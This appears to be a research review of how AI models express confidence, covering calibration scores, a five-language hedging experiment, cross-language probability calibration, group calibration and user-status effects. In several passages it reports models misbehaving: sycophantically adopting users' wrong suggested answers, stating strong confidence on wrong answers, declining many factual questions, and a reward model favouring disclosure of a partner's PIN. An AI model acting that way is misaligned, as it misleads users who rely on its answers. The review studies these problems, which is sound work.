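| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
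| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied. Gemini answered more questions correctly, but Claude's confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong. The volunteer's confidence was the most informative of all, though this was one person with internet access and a minute per question. Flash-Lite would have scored much better if it had stated 55% confidence on every question.

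One Google model had one of the best scores and another had the worst. Anthropic's models ranged from 0.103 to 0.251 and OpenAI's from 0.117 to 0.141, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its calibration. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.141 when set to reason briefly and 0.117 at its standard setting. The underlying model was the same in both cases, so the influence of its raters presumably was too.

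Written rules affected the scores because some models refused to quote from books, mostly for copyright reasons, and the researchers counted each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. A model following a copyright policy could therefore get the same score as one that guessed and honestly reported its uncertainty. The questions were all in English, so the results don't show whether any of these models is equally well calibrated in another language.

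Even a consistent difference between developers' models wouldn't reveal its cause, because companies differ in their training text, raters, rules, graders and choice of tests all at once. Claude Opus 4.5 may have declined a third of the factual questions because of Anthropic's constitution, its raters' preferences or a training method it hasn't described. A developer could separate these causes by training copies of one base model and changing one thing in each, such as the raters' nationality or the penalty for a wrong answer.

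## An experiment in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin

A model trained on American raters' judgments might express the same confidence in every language, or it might adopt different habits in each, as bilingual people sometimes do. Rathi and colleagues tested this by giving three models the same questions in five languages, then asking bilingual people whether they would rely on answers worded as the models had worded theirs. The researchers concluded that models broadly follow the habits of the language they are using, and hedge most in Japanese. But the bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging may not keep them from relying on wrong answers.

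### How the models answered

The questions came from MMLU, an English multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A Japanese version already existed, translated by machine and then checked by hand. Rathi and colleagues used its 7,494 questions and translated the English originals into French, German and Mandarin with Google Translate. They tested GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta officially supports French and German in these Llama models, but not Japanese or Mandarin.

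Models rarely use epistemic markers unless someone asks for them, so each prompt began with ten example questions and answers, with a comment after each answer such as "It might be B" or "I'm sure it's A". Five of the comments expressed certainty and five expressed doubt. To make the comments sound natural, the researchers asked ten people per language to write expressions of certainty and doubt, then used the most common ones. They ran the test with three sets of example questions, which produced 22,482 answers per model in each language.

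The examples taught the models how to hedge but couldn't teach them to hedge only on questions they were likely to get wrong. In one English prompt, the comment on an elementary question about diodes is "It might be B", and the comment on a question about memory is "There is no doubt that it is A", although both answers are right.

Three people per language then rated the certainty of GPT-4o's comments from 1 to 7. Ratings of 1 or 2 counted as hedges, 3 to 5 as moderate markers, and 6 or 7 as strengtheners, and each comment received the majority's category. For the Llama models, the researchers trained classifiers to imitate these ratings.

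### GPT-4o's markers in each language

In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's marked answers contained hedges, compared with 9% in French and 4% in English. Strengtheners appeared in 42% of its marked answers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. These results fit the usual account of how speakers of these languages express certainty, although little evidence supports that account for German and Mandarin.

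GPT-4o favoured hedges in Japanese and strengtheners in Mandarin, even though its examples had about as many of each in every language. This is good evidence that its habits vary by language, but the experiment can't show whether those habits came from training text, raters or something else. The example phrases may also have contributed to the difference, since speakers of each language wrote them. If Japanese speakers usually express certainty more mildly than Mandarin speakers do, GPT-4o could have picked that up from the prompt. Researchers could check this by translating one set of phrases into all five languages.

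The percentages also leave out many answers. GPT-4o often ignored the format or gave no marker, and the researchers dropped those answers:

| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a usable marker | 29% | 89% | 55% | 77% | 23% |
| Error rate on all questions | 19.0% | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.9% | 24.3% |
| Error rate of answers with strengtheners | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% | 18% |

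Of all answers, including the dropped ones, about 12% in English, 19% in Mandarin and 29% in German contained strengtheners, which puts Mandarin behind German. The contrast between Japanese and English is more robust, with hedges in roughly 45% of all Japanese answers and 1% of all English ones.

### Wrong answers in confident words

The table's last row gives what Rathi and colleagues call the overconfidence rate, the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. It was lowest in English and highest in Mandarin.

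Much of this difference may be because GPT-4o makes more mistakes outside English. More of its strongly worded answers would be wrong even if it chose its words in the same way. The overall error rate is about 5 percentage points higher in Mandarin than in English, and the error rate of strongly worded answers is about 7 points higher. In Japanese, both rates are about 4 points higher than in English. The comparison is rough because the overall rates also cover questions to which GPT-4o gave no usable marker.

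How bad these error rates are depends on what readers take the words to mean. The strengtheners in GPT-4o's English answers included "I am confident that it is" as well as "It is definitely". About 89% of the strongly worded English answers were right, and the American accountants took "virtually certain" to mean about 92%. For readers like them, GPT-4o would be only slightly overconfident in English, but more so in Mandarin, where 82% of the strongly worded answers were right.

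GPT-4o was at least somewhat more accurate when it used strengtheners. The Llama models were about equally accurate whichever kind of marker they used, so a reader could learn little from their wording in any language. The smaller Llama model's German results are also suspect. It got 23% of the questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Weak German alone shouldn't produce a score below chance, so the translation or the answer format may have caused problems. The 77% error rate among its strongly worded German answers is therefore poor evidence of how it expresses confidence in German.

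### When people rely on an answer

To find out how readers respond to these markers, Rathi and colleagues used a task first used in *Relying on the Unreliable*. People see only the opening words of an answer and choose whether to rely on it. In the original experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people in the United States 106 such questions each. They relied on 89% of answers with strengtheners, 86% of plain statements and about 10% of answers with hedges.

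So they treated a plain statement almost as if it explicitly expressed certainty. Sample ratings published by Tao and colleagues show a similar but weaker pattern. Five people gave an average confidence of 78 out of 100 to a plain statement about where two people met, 90 to a sentence beginning "I'm positive", and 55 to one with "If I recall correctly, it might have been". These are single sentences about different facts, so the exact differences between the ratings mean little.

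Zhou and colleagues also ran a 50-round game in which people saw the whole answer and learned after each round whether it was right. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got no points for looking the answer up instead. One group of 25 saw strengtheners only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the strengthened answers and 1% of the hedged ones.

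A second group saw five strongly worded mistakes in the first 20 rounds. In the remaining rounds the markers were reliable again, but these players made the right choice only 86% of the time. Players who had instead seen five hedged right answers recovered to 98%. Strongly worded mistakes seem to impair later choices more than hedged right answers do. However, the researchers removed the worst-performing fifth of participants to screen out careless ones, so ordinary users might not learn as well as these players.

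Rathi and colleagues took their version of the task from *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which also found that people judge a phrase against how the speaker usually talks. Fifty people played with two simulated AI assistants. Each assistant used moderate phrases such as "I believe it's" in 20 of its 30 answers. In the other ten, one used strengtheners and the other used hedges. People relied significantly less on the moderate phrases when the assistant otherwise sounded certain. Similarly, a hedge could convey less doubt in a language whose speakers hedge often.

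### The same readers in two languages

Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilinguals for each of French, German and Japanese, who all rated their proficiency as advanced or better. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. In each language, five answers began with a hedge, 15 with a moderate marker and five with a strengthener, and the other five were plain statements.

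The researchers left Mandarin out because the models had produced too few hedges in it for the task. Strengtheners made up a larger share of GPT-4o's marked answers in Mandarin than in the other languages, and its strongly worded answers were wrong most often in Mandarin. Chinese readers could discount strengtheners if they see them often, which would reduce the danger, but nobody tested this.

Each person answered in both languages, which is a good design because someone who trusts machines easily will probably do so in both. The mix of markers was also the same in both halves, so differences in reliance can't come from one assistant sounding more confident than the other during the game, as they did in *Rel-A.I.* They could still come from expectations that people bring to each language.

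Participants relied on French and German hedges and moderate markers about as much as on English ones. They relied slightly less on plain statements in both languages, and less on strengtheners in German. In Japanese, they relied more on every kind of marker.

Rathi and colleagues attribute the extra reliance on Japanese hedges to Japanese usage. If people hedge by default, a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt, as with the speakers who said "I think" out of good manners. The same explanation can cover strengtheners, which stand out more in a language where people seldom use them. The researchers report increased reliance only for answers with markers. If the participants had trusted the AI more whenever it wrote in Japanese, they should have relied more on its plain statements too.

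### Calculating the risk

Rathi and colleagues combine the results on models and readers into a measure they call overreliance risk:

Overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers that people rely on × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o, this gives:

English: 66.34% × 11.26% = 7.47%

Japanese: 78.91% × 14.85% = 11.72%

The share of strongly worded answers that were wrong and that readers would rely on was about 7.5% in English, 8.71% in French, 9.55% in German and about 11.7% in Japanese. For the smaller Llama model, it was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

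Readers' behaviour accounts for only part of the gap between the English risk (7.47%) and the Japanese risk (11.72%). If GPT-4o's strongly worded Japanese answers were wrong only as often as its English ones, the Japanese risk would fall to 8.9%, closing about two-thirds of the gap. The English reliance figure is an average over all three groups of bilinguals, so this calculation doesn't compare Japanese speakers' reliance in Japanese with their own reliance in English.

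The two numbers in each product also cover different subjects, since the reliance rates come from geography trivia and the error rates from all kinds of MMLU questions. In *Rel-A.I.*, people relied on answers more in computational subjects like maths than in law or philosophy, even when the wording was equally confident.

A more serious limitation is that the measure does not account for how often a model uses strengtheners. Hedging more could protect Japanese readers by leaving fewer strongly worded answers for them to rely on. In English, 42% of GPT-4o's marked answers had strengtheners, so readers would rely on about 3.1 strongly worded mistakes per 100 marked answers. In Japanese, 59% had hedges, so at most 41% could have strengtheners. Readers would then rely on 4.8 such mistakes at that maximum, but no more than in English if 27% or fewer had strengtheners.

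Readers may also accept mistakes that are hedged. Suppose GPT-4o gives 100 marked answers in Japanese, 59 of them hedged, and a quarter of those 59 are wrong. Readers who rely on 10% of hedged answers, as the Americans did, would accept about 1.5 of these mistakes, while readers who rely on 30% would accept about 4.4. Because hedges are common in GPT-4o's Japanese, even a moderate tendency to ignore them could cancel the benefit of using fewer strengtheners.

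So the argument that local habits don't protect readers rests mainly on the reliance experiment, not on the 11.72%. The evidence from that experiment is fairly limited, since 45 people each saw five hedged answers in Japanese, for a total of 225 decisions.

### Is "I think" a hedge in Japanese?

Most of the hedges GPT-4o used most often in Japanese contained *to omou*, the usual equivalent of "I think". Raters of the Japanese answers classified "I think it's X" as a hedge, while raters of the French and German answers classified its equivalents, *je pense que c'est X* and *ich denke, dass es X ist*, as moderate markers. GPT-4o's most common English hedges were more tentative, such as "It could be X" and "It might be X".

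This affects both halves of the central result. If *to omou* belongs with the moderate markers, GPT-4o hedges in Japanese much less often than 59% of the time, and its use of markers there looks more like its use in French. And if the Japanese hedges were closer to "I think it's" than to "It could be", people may have relied on them more because they sounded more certain, rather than because they discounted the hedging. Rathi and colleagues describe the English hedges as translations of the Japanese ones, but they selected the phrases for each language from the models' answers in that language.

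The Japanese raters may have been right, since *to omou* might sound weaker to them than *ich denke* does to a German. But the researchers chose the raters from the people who agreed best with their own ratings of 15 answers per language, so the categories partly reflect the researchers' own sense of these words.

Even after this selection, agreement was modest. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, was 0.45 in English, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin. Most disagreements were about whether a marker was moderate or strong, and the 80% figure for Mandarin depends on that distinction.

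On either reading, a developer who counted every *to omou* as a clear expression of doubt would overestimate how cautious it makes readers. It is less certain that GPT-4o has learned to hedge like a Japanese speaker. Asking bilinguals how much they would rely on "I think it's X" and on its literal Japanese translation would help settle this.

### Prompts and translations

The experiment measured what models do when someone asks for markers and supplies ten examples. Ordinary users do neither. If GPT-4o behaves like the older models in *Relying on the Unreliable*, users in every language will mostly see plain statements, which sound confident, and differences in hedging will matter less in everyday use than the experiment suggests.

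Machine translation is another weak point. Rathi and colleagues used Google Translate for the French, German and Mandarin MMLU questions, and for the geography questions in all three bilingual groups. People had corrected the Japanese MMLU questions by hand. A clumsy translation can make a question harder, which raises the error rate, and it can make an assistant sound less competent. *Rel-A.I.* found that people relied more on assistants they considered competent, so poor translation could affect readers' choices as well as models' answers.

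Translation problems can produce a spurious effect. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik tested whether AI judges penalise hedged answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. A small pilot suggested a large penalty, but it mostly disappeared when they repaired the multilingual templates that generated the answers and added quality checks. They studied AI judges, so this doesn't overturn the results on human readers, but it is a good reason to repeat the reliance task with phrases and questions that native speakers have checked.

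### English habits in other languages

Rathi and colleagues worry that models may carry a habit of sounding sure from English into other languages. A model trained on several languages can use what it learned from English text when it answers in a language with less training text. Earlier research found that a multilingual model also picked up an English "accent" in its grammar, and the habit of sounding sure could spread in the same way.

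Their own results count against a strong version of this idea. If GPT-4o simply applied English habits in every language, its mix of markers should have been similar in all five. English habits also can't easily explain why it used strengtheners more in Mandarin than in English.

A weaker accent is still possible, since English might pull a model's Japanese only part of the way towards English. The experiment couldn't detect this because it didn't have Japanese speakers answer the same questions and add their own markers. If the speakers hedged 80% of their answers, GPT-4o's 59% would suggest such a pull, but if they hedged 40%, GPT-4o would be hedging more than Japanese speakers do.

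The type of text a model learns from may matter as much as the language. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models without RLHF. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia expressed uncertainty in less than 1% of their answers, while an English GPT-2 model trained on web pages did so in about 4% to 6%. GPT-4o showed the opposite contrast. The Japanese models may have copied encyclopedia writers, who don't normally say that they aren't sure. However, the test used only ten questions in Japanese, and its result depends on which markers the researchers counted.

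The same study included a model trained on Classical Chinese, which expressed uncertainty more often on subjects its training text covered (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Classical Chinese writers used set phrases such as "This foolish minister does not know" as a courtesy. The model seems to have learned these polite phrases without learning to use them when it lacked an answer.

### Newer models

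GPT-4o is now more than two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the five-language experiment on newer models. Research on related questions suggests that newer models may give somewhat different results.

Liu and Cohan examined whether models rank markers by confidence in the same order from one test to another. When they counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, the average rank correlation was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. When they excluded it, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. For these models, whether an answer contains a hedge at all seems more informative than which hedge it contains. Rathi and colleagues dropped answers without markers, so a repeat of the five-language experiment should keep them.

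*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) compared languages directly, but with maths problems, some of which had no solution. The researchers trained a program to predict from a model's activations whether the model internally treated a problem as solvable, then checked whether this prediction agreed with the model's written verdict. In models from the Gemma and Qwen families, the two agreed more often in French and Greek than in English. In Llama 3.1 8B, the least multilingual of the models, they agreed most often in English and least often in Greek. Mentioning in the prompt that a problem might have no solution improved agreement in every model, but least in English. Verdicts on maths problems are very different from hedges about geography, but these results suggest that newer multilingual models don't always express uncertainty most faithfully in English.

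## Confidence scores in high-resource and low-resource languages

GPT-4o got more questions wrong outside English, so more of its strongly worded answers were wrong too. The same can happen when a model states its confidence as a percentage. Suppose a model's average stated confidence is 80% in both English and Swahili, but only 75% of its English answers and 50% of its Swahili answers are right. It would be overconfident by 30 points in Swahili, compared with 5 in English.

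The model may contain information that its Swahili answers are often wrong but still state 80% because the people it learned from, most of them English speakers, usually sounded about that sure. Or it may fail to detect that it is worse at Swahili, in which case the score need not reflect any community's norms.

### Probabilities and stated confidence

Most researchers who study calibration across languages measure a model's confidence by the probability it computes for its answer, rather than by asking it how sure it is. A model that gives option B a probability of 0.62 counts as 62% confident. Users don't normally see this number. Training can raise or lower it, but a norm of expression concerns what speakers convey to listeners, so only verbalized confidence can reflect one directly.

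Lin and colleagues noted that a right answer can also have a low probability because there are many ways to phrase it, as is often the case in translation. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) compared probabilities with verbalized confidence in translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. Human annotators had already marked the errors. The researchers asked two models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, how confident they were in each part of their translations, without telling them that the translations were their own.

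Stated confidence and probability were both slightly better than chance at finding the errors, and neither was consistently better than the other. They were also barely correlated, with an average rank correlation between −0.07 and 0.16 depending on the model and the way of asking, so a result about one can't be assumed to hold for the other. Labels such as "fairly certain" were better calibrated than numbers when the models rated whole words (an ECE of 0.09 against 0.24 for Llama), although the researchers had decided which percentage each label stood for.

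### English and everything else

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured probability-based calibration in eight families of open models, using human-translated multiple-choice tests. On one of these tests, MMMLU, the 15 languages fall into three groups: English, eight other high-resource languages such as German and Japanese, and six low-resource ones (Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba). These are the averages for two of the models:

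| | LLaMA3 accuracy | LLaMA3 ECE | Aya accuracy | Aya ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 0.046 | 57.4% | 0.207 |
| Other high-resource | 44.8% | 0.238 | 51.0% | 0.247 |
| Low-resource | 36.3% | 0.230 | 38.0% | 0.296 |

LLaMA3 was well calibrated only in English. It was no better calibrated in other high-resource languages than in low-resource ones, partly because of Chinese, where its ECE was 0.419 and it answered only 23.1% of the questions correctly, below chance. Without Chinese, the high-resource ECE falls to 0.213, still close to the low-resource ECE.

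LLaMA3 tended to be underconfident outside English, so a model that is weaker in a language isn't always overconfident in it. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, with an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 49% across languages.

A model can also have a low ECE when most of its answers are wrong. LLaMA3's second-lowest ECE, 0.082, was in Yoruba, where it answered only 27.4% of the questions correctly. Its probabilities were appropriately low, but they gave a Yoruba speaker little help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

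A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and normally only the last layer produces probabilities. Zhou and colleagues also applied the calculation that produces these probabilities to earlier layers, to see how much probability each gave to the answer the model eventually chose. Calibration improved all the way to the last layer in English, but in most other languages it was best a little earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3, and then got worse.

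Averaging the better-calibrated layers for each language cut LLaMA3's ECE from 0.224 to 0.060 and Aya's from 0.244 to 0.114. It also raised the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one from 64% to 73% in LLaMA3, but hardly changed it in Aya. So LLaMA3 contained some information about its mistakes that its last layers obscured. Zhou and colleagues suspect that English-centred training specialised the last layers for English, but they didn't train any models to check.

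### How English training can raise confidence in Yoruba

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, fine-tuned three base models on sample answers in high-resource languages. They then tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one in 29 languages and the other in 42. In Yoruba, which was not in the fine-tuning data, the models' accuracy stayed the same, but the probabilities they assigned to their answers rose.

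The table shows averages over the 42 languages, using one of the fine-tuning datasets, OpenHermes. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6%, 0.051 | 37.2%, 0.317 | 37.0%, 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4%, 0.041 | 37.2%, 0.053 | 37.4%, 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1%, 0.023 | 43.9%, 0.071 | 43.8%, 0.032 |

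Gemma changed most. Its average confidence was at most about 38% before fine-tuning and, if its later errors were all overconfidence, about 69% afterward. Its accuracy rose by less than 5 points.

On the 29-language test, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.132 after fine-tuning, while its accuracy rose. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning made calibration worse in every language is therefore too strong.

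Fine-tuning in one language can make a model more confident in others because it uses mostly the same weights for all of them. Fine-tuning rewards the model for giving the sample answer a higher probability, all the way up to 100%. This can make its probabilities more extreme in Yoruba as well, without teaching it any facts that would help it answer Yoruba questions. Huang and colleagues also propose, but didn't directly test, that fine-tuning makes the features a model extracts from text less varied, which earlier theory links to worse calibration on unfamiliar material.

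Label smoothing changes the target. Instead of training the model towards a probability of 1 for the sample answer, developers set aside a small share, β, and spread it evenly over all K options:

Target for the sample answer = 1 − β + β/K

With β at 0.1 and four options, the target is 92.5% for the sample answer and 2.5% for each of the others. Going above 92.5% now worsens the model's training score, which discourages extreme confidence. The table shows that smoothing undid most of the damage with almost no loss of accuracy.

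But the target is the same for easy and hard questions, so smoothing doesn't teach the model which answers, or which languages, deserve more doubt. In the opening example, it would lower the 80% confidence in both languages. If confidence fell to 65%, the model would be underconfident by 10 points in English and still overconfident by 15 in Swahili.

### One threshold for 14 languages

Such errors matter most when software acts on a confidence score. Decision models are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a message is harmful. A company might accept any decision above a certain confidence and send the rest to a person or a larger model.

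Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 of these models in 14 languages. They compared results on the same questions in English and in each other language, so differences in the questions can't explain the results. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, but the models' confidence, as measured by their probabilities, fell by only 1.8. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0.

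Translation quality still matters with parallel items. In all 23 comparisons, the models did better on translations by a language model than on human ones. On a reading test in Tamil, accuracy fell by 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 points with the language model's. Some of a model's apparent weakness in a language may therefore come from the translation.

For each model, the researchers found the confidence threshold above which 95% of its English decisions were right. Above the same threshold, 90% of Tamil decisions were right. A company using that threshold would accept about 800 of every 1,000 Tamil decisions, and 80 of them would be wrong. Raising the threshold until 95% were right would cut the mistakes to 30, but the company would then accept only about 600 decisions and have to handle 400 requests some other way, instead of 200. It would also need a few hundred Tamil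 examples with known answers to find the right threshold.

A shared confidence threshold can also give languages unequal access to a larger model. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ranked questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu by a small model's confidence and passed those with the lowest confidence to a larger model. The share passed on differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Passing on an equal share from each language instead caused little loss in overall accuracy.

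Du and colleagues also separated the effect of the starting model from the effect of developers' later training. Language explained 60% of the variation in accuracy losses, the starting model explained 34%, and differences among decision models built on the same starting model explained 3%. In Tamil, all eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost at least 13.6 points, while none of the other 17 lost more than 5.7.

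Later training had more influence on whether confidence fell along with accuracy. Differences among models built from the same starting model explained 22% of the variation in how much overconfidence grew outside English, about as much as the starting model did. Before decision training, Gemma 4's accuracy was 2.8 points lower outside English, but its confidence was 0.2 points higher. The researchers' decision training reduced this 3-point gap to between 1.1 and 2.1 points, though it barely changed the loss of accuracy.

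Fine-tuning helped in the experiments by Du and colleagues but mostly hurt in those by Huang and colleagues. This may be because Du and colleagues trained models on the kind of decision they later tested, not on general instructions. Label smoothing didn't help confidence follow accuracy across languages in their experiments. The gap was 1.8 points with label smoothing and 1.1 without it, a difference small enough to be noise.

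### A habit of speech or a failure to notice?

These probability results show that models can be more overconfident outside English even without learned habits of expressing uncertainty. Such habits could still add to the overconfidence, because stated confidence often leaves out information that the model has.

The best evidence comes from *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026). The researchers asked Qwen3 8B factual questions in six languages and had it state its confidence in the language of the question. They also trained probes, simple formulas that predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. On one set of questions in Japanese, right answers had a higher stated confidence than wrong ones 67% of the time. A probe trained on Japanese answers scored right answers above wrong ones 87% of the time. Even a probe trained only on French distinguished right answers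 from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in Spanish and Russian, though not in Japanese.

Qwen3 8B got 12% of those Japanese questions right, and its ECE of 0.72 implies an average stated confidence of roughly 84%. In Spanish, it got 18% right, with an average stated confidence of roughly 77%. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in other languages, but Qwen's percentages show no similar caution. Its percentages may not follow any community's norm. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

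Models sometimes state lower confidence when working with languages other than English. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models rated how difficult texts were to read, and their average confidence was 0.81 for English texts and 0.77 for others. The English texts were not the same as the others, though, so language may not be the reason for the difference.

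In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang and Kim (2026) examined wrong answers that came from misunderstanding the question. The models often expressed uncertainty about the question's meaning while reasoning, but still gave confident final answers. In those cases, a failure to notice that they might have misunderstood can't fully explain their confidence.

Researchers could separate the two explanations for the Swahili gap by having a model answer in Swahili, then asking how confident it is in that answer, once in Swahili and once in English. Because the answer is the same both times, a consistent difference in confidence would have to come from the language of the request.

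Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models in six languages in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*. They asked each model whether its own answer was true, and changed only the language of that request. They measured confidence as the probability of the word "True", rather than asking the model to state its confidence. Average expected calibration error (ECE) shifted by up to 0.04. One correct French answer got a confidence of 1.00 when the request was in English or French, and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. Some of the shift may have come from mixing languages, because "True" and "False" stayed in English throughout.

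If the model stated 80% in both languages, it could still be applying one habit to both. Letting it pass on questions could help test this. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two, and passing earns nothing, so the model should answer only when it is more than 67% sure. If it stated 80% but passed on most Swahili questions, its stated confidence would be higher than the confidence it acted on. If it kept answering and losing points, it more likely failed to detect its weakness in Swahili. Since some models rarely pass on anything, the researchers should also include English questions hard enough that the model gets half of them wrong.

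Even if a model has a clear pattern in how it expresses confidence, that pattern might not come from English speakers. Researchers could test for English influence by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same English answers, one with high stated confidence and the other with low, and checking whether the first copy also states higher confidence in Swahili.

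## Dialect, identity and social rank of the user

Two people who use the same language can get different answers from a model because they phrase a question differently or tell the model different things about themselves. A model that is well calibrated on average could therefore be overconfident with some users and underconfident with others.

### Calibration within groups

A model is calibrated within a group if its stated confidence matches the share of right answers that the group receives. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to each of two groups, always states 80% confidence, and gets 90 right for the first group and 70 for the second. Overall, 160 of the 200 answers (80%) are right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Within each group the ECE is 0.10, because the model is underconfident by 10 percentage points with the first group and overconfident by 10 with the second.

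Replacing 80% with another number wouldn't solve this, because the first group needs 90% and the second needs 70%. As *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) points out, methods that adjust only the score can't separate answers with the same score. The model needs more information, such as the subject of the question.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed multicalibration, a stricter standard that requires predictions to be calibrated on many subsets of a population at once. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applied it to language models, using groups of prompts that can overlap. For example, a model might be underconfident on prompts about US state capitals and overconfident on prompts about academic citations.

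Calibration can differ between users because different people ask different questions. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured the confidence of two models before they answered questions in English and in Marathi, a language of western India. GPT-5.4's expected calibration error was 0.195 on English trivia and 0.205 on trivia translated into Marathi, but 0.421 on questions about local subjects. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0.071, 0.122 and 0.378. On the local questions, both models' confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A Marathi speaker who asks about her own region could therefore get badly calibrated answers even if the model's answers don't depend on who she is.

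### Answering a boss or a monarch

Ulmer and colleagues tested whether a model's expressions of confidence depend on its relationship to the person asking. They asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions, in a neutral setting and in eight role-plays. The model might play an employee answering a boss, a citizen answering a monarch, or a suspect answering an interrogator. They instructed it to choose whether to express its confidence as a percentage, in words or not at all.

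In the neutral setting, most models either expressed their confidence in only one form, words or a percentage, or gave no sign of it. When answering a monarch, they almost always expressed their confidence, and they often used both forms despite instructions to pick one.

This resembles human deference, since people are more likely to hedge when they speak to someone of higher status, such as a manager, teacher or parent. But the researchers counted every expression of confidence here, so "I am 99% certain" would count as much as "perhaps". The role descriptions also supplied motives. The employee wanted to impress the boss by being thorough, and the citizen wanted to make the best possible impression. The models may have been responding to those motives rather than to rank.

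Calibration also varied drastically between roles, although the questions were the same. For percentages, Ulmer and colleagues used ECE. For words, they used Yule's Y, which measures whether strengtheners go with right answers and hedges with wrong ones:

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

Here a is the number of strengthened right answers, b strengthened wrong ones, c hedged right ones and d hedged wrong ones. If a model strengthens 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and hedges 10 right answers and 40 wrong ones, Y is (40 − 10)/(40 + 10), or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect use, and −1 means the model does the reverse, hedging right answers and strengthening wrong ones.

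Across the experiments on roles and subjects, expected calibration error (ECE) reached 0.44 and Y ranged from almost perfect to almost completely backwards, but the extreme values of Y may mean little. If a model strengthened 249 answers and hedged one that happened to be wrong, Y would be 1 even if half of the strengthened answers were also wrong. The changes in ECE are better evidence that a user can't learn what a model's confidence means in one setting and rely on it in another.

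### Users who sound unsure

Users also show how sure they are themselves, and language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, a habit called sycophancy. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, added a suggested answer to each question, sometimes followed by a statement that the user was about 20% or 80% sure of it. These are the falls in accuracy, in percentage points, when the suggestion was wrong:

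| Model | User 80% sure | User 20% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.3 | 17.5 |

A user's suggestion did nearly as much damage when she said she was 20% sure, meaning she was probably wrong, as when she expressed confidence. The models evidently gave her doubt too little weight.

Sicilia and colleagues found that when simulated users' stated confidence matched how often they were right, estimates of the model's confidence were slightly less accurate for unsure users and slightly more accurate for sure ones. Ulmer and colleagues cite this work as showing that a user's uncertainty influences the model's, but Sicilia and colleagues didn't report whether the model's confidence rose and fell with the user's. It is still unclear whether a user's doubt makes a model express more doubt. If it does, people who phrase questions tentatively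 out of politeness would get more hedges about the same facts.

### African American Language and reward models

African American Language is a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own grammar and pronunciation. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (*Rejected Dialects*, 2025) tested how 17 reward models score it. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used a program to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language. They checked how often each model still scored the preferred answer higher.

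Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically reliable in 12 of them. One reward model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but favoured an answer that gave out a PIN when the prompt was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

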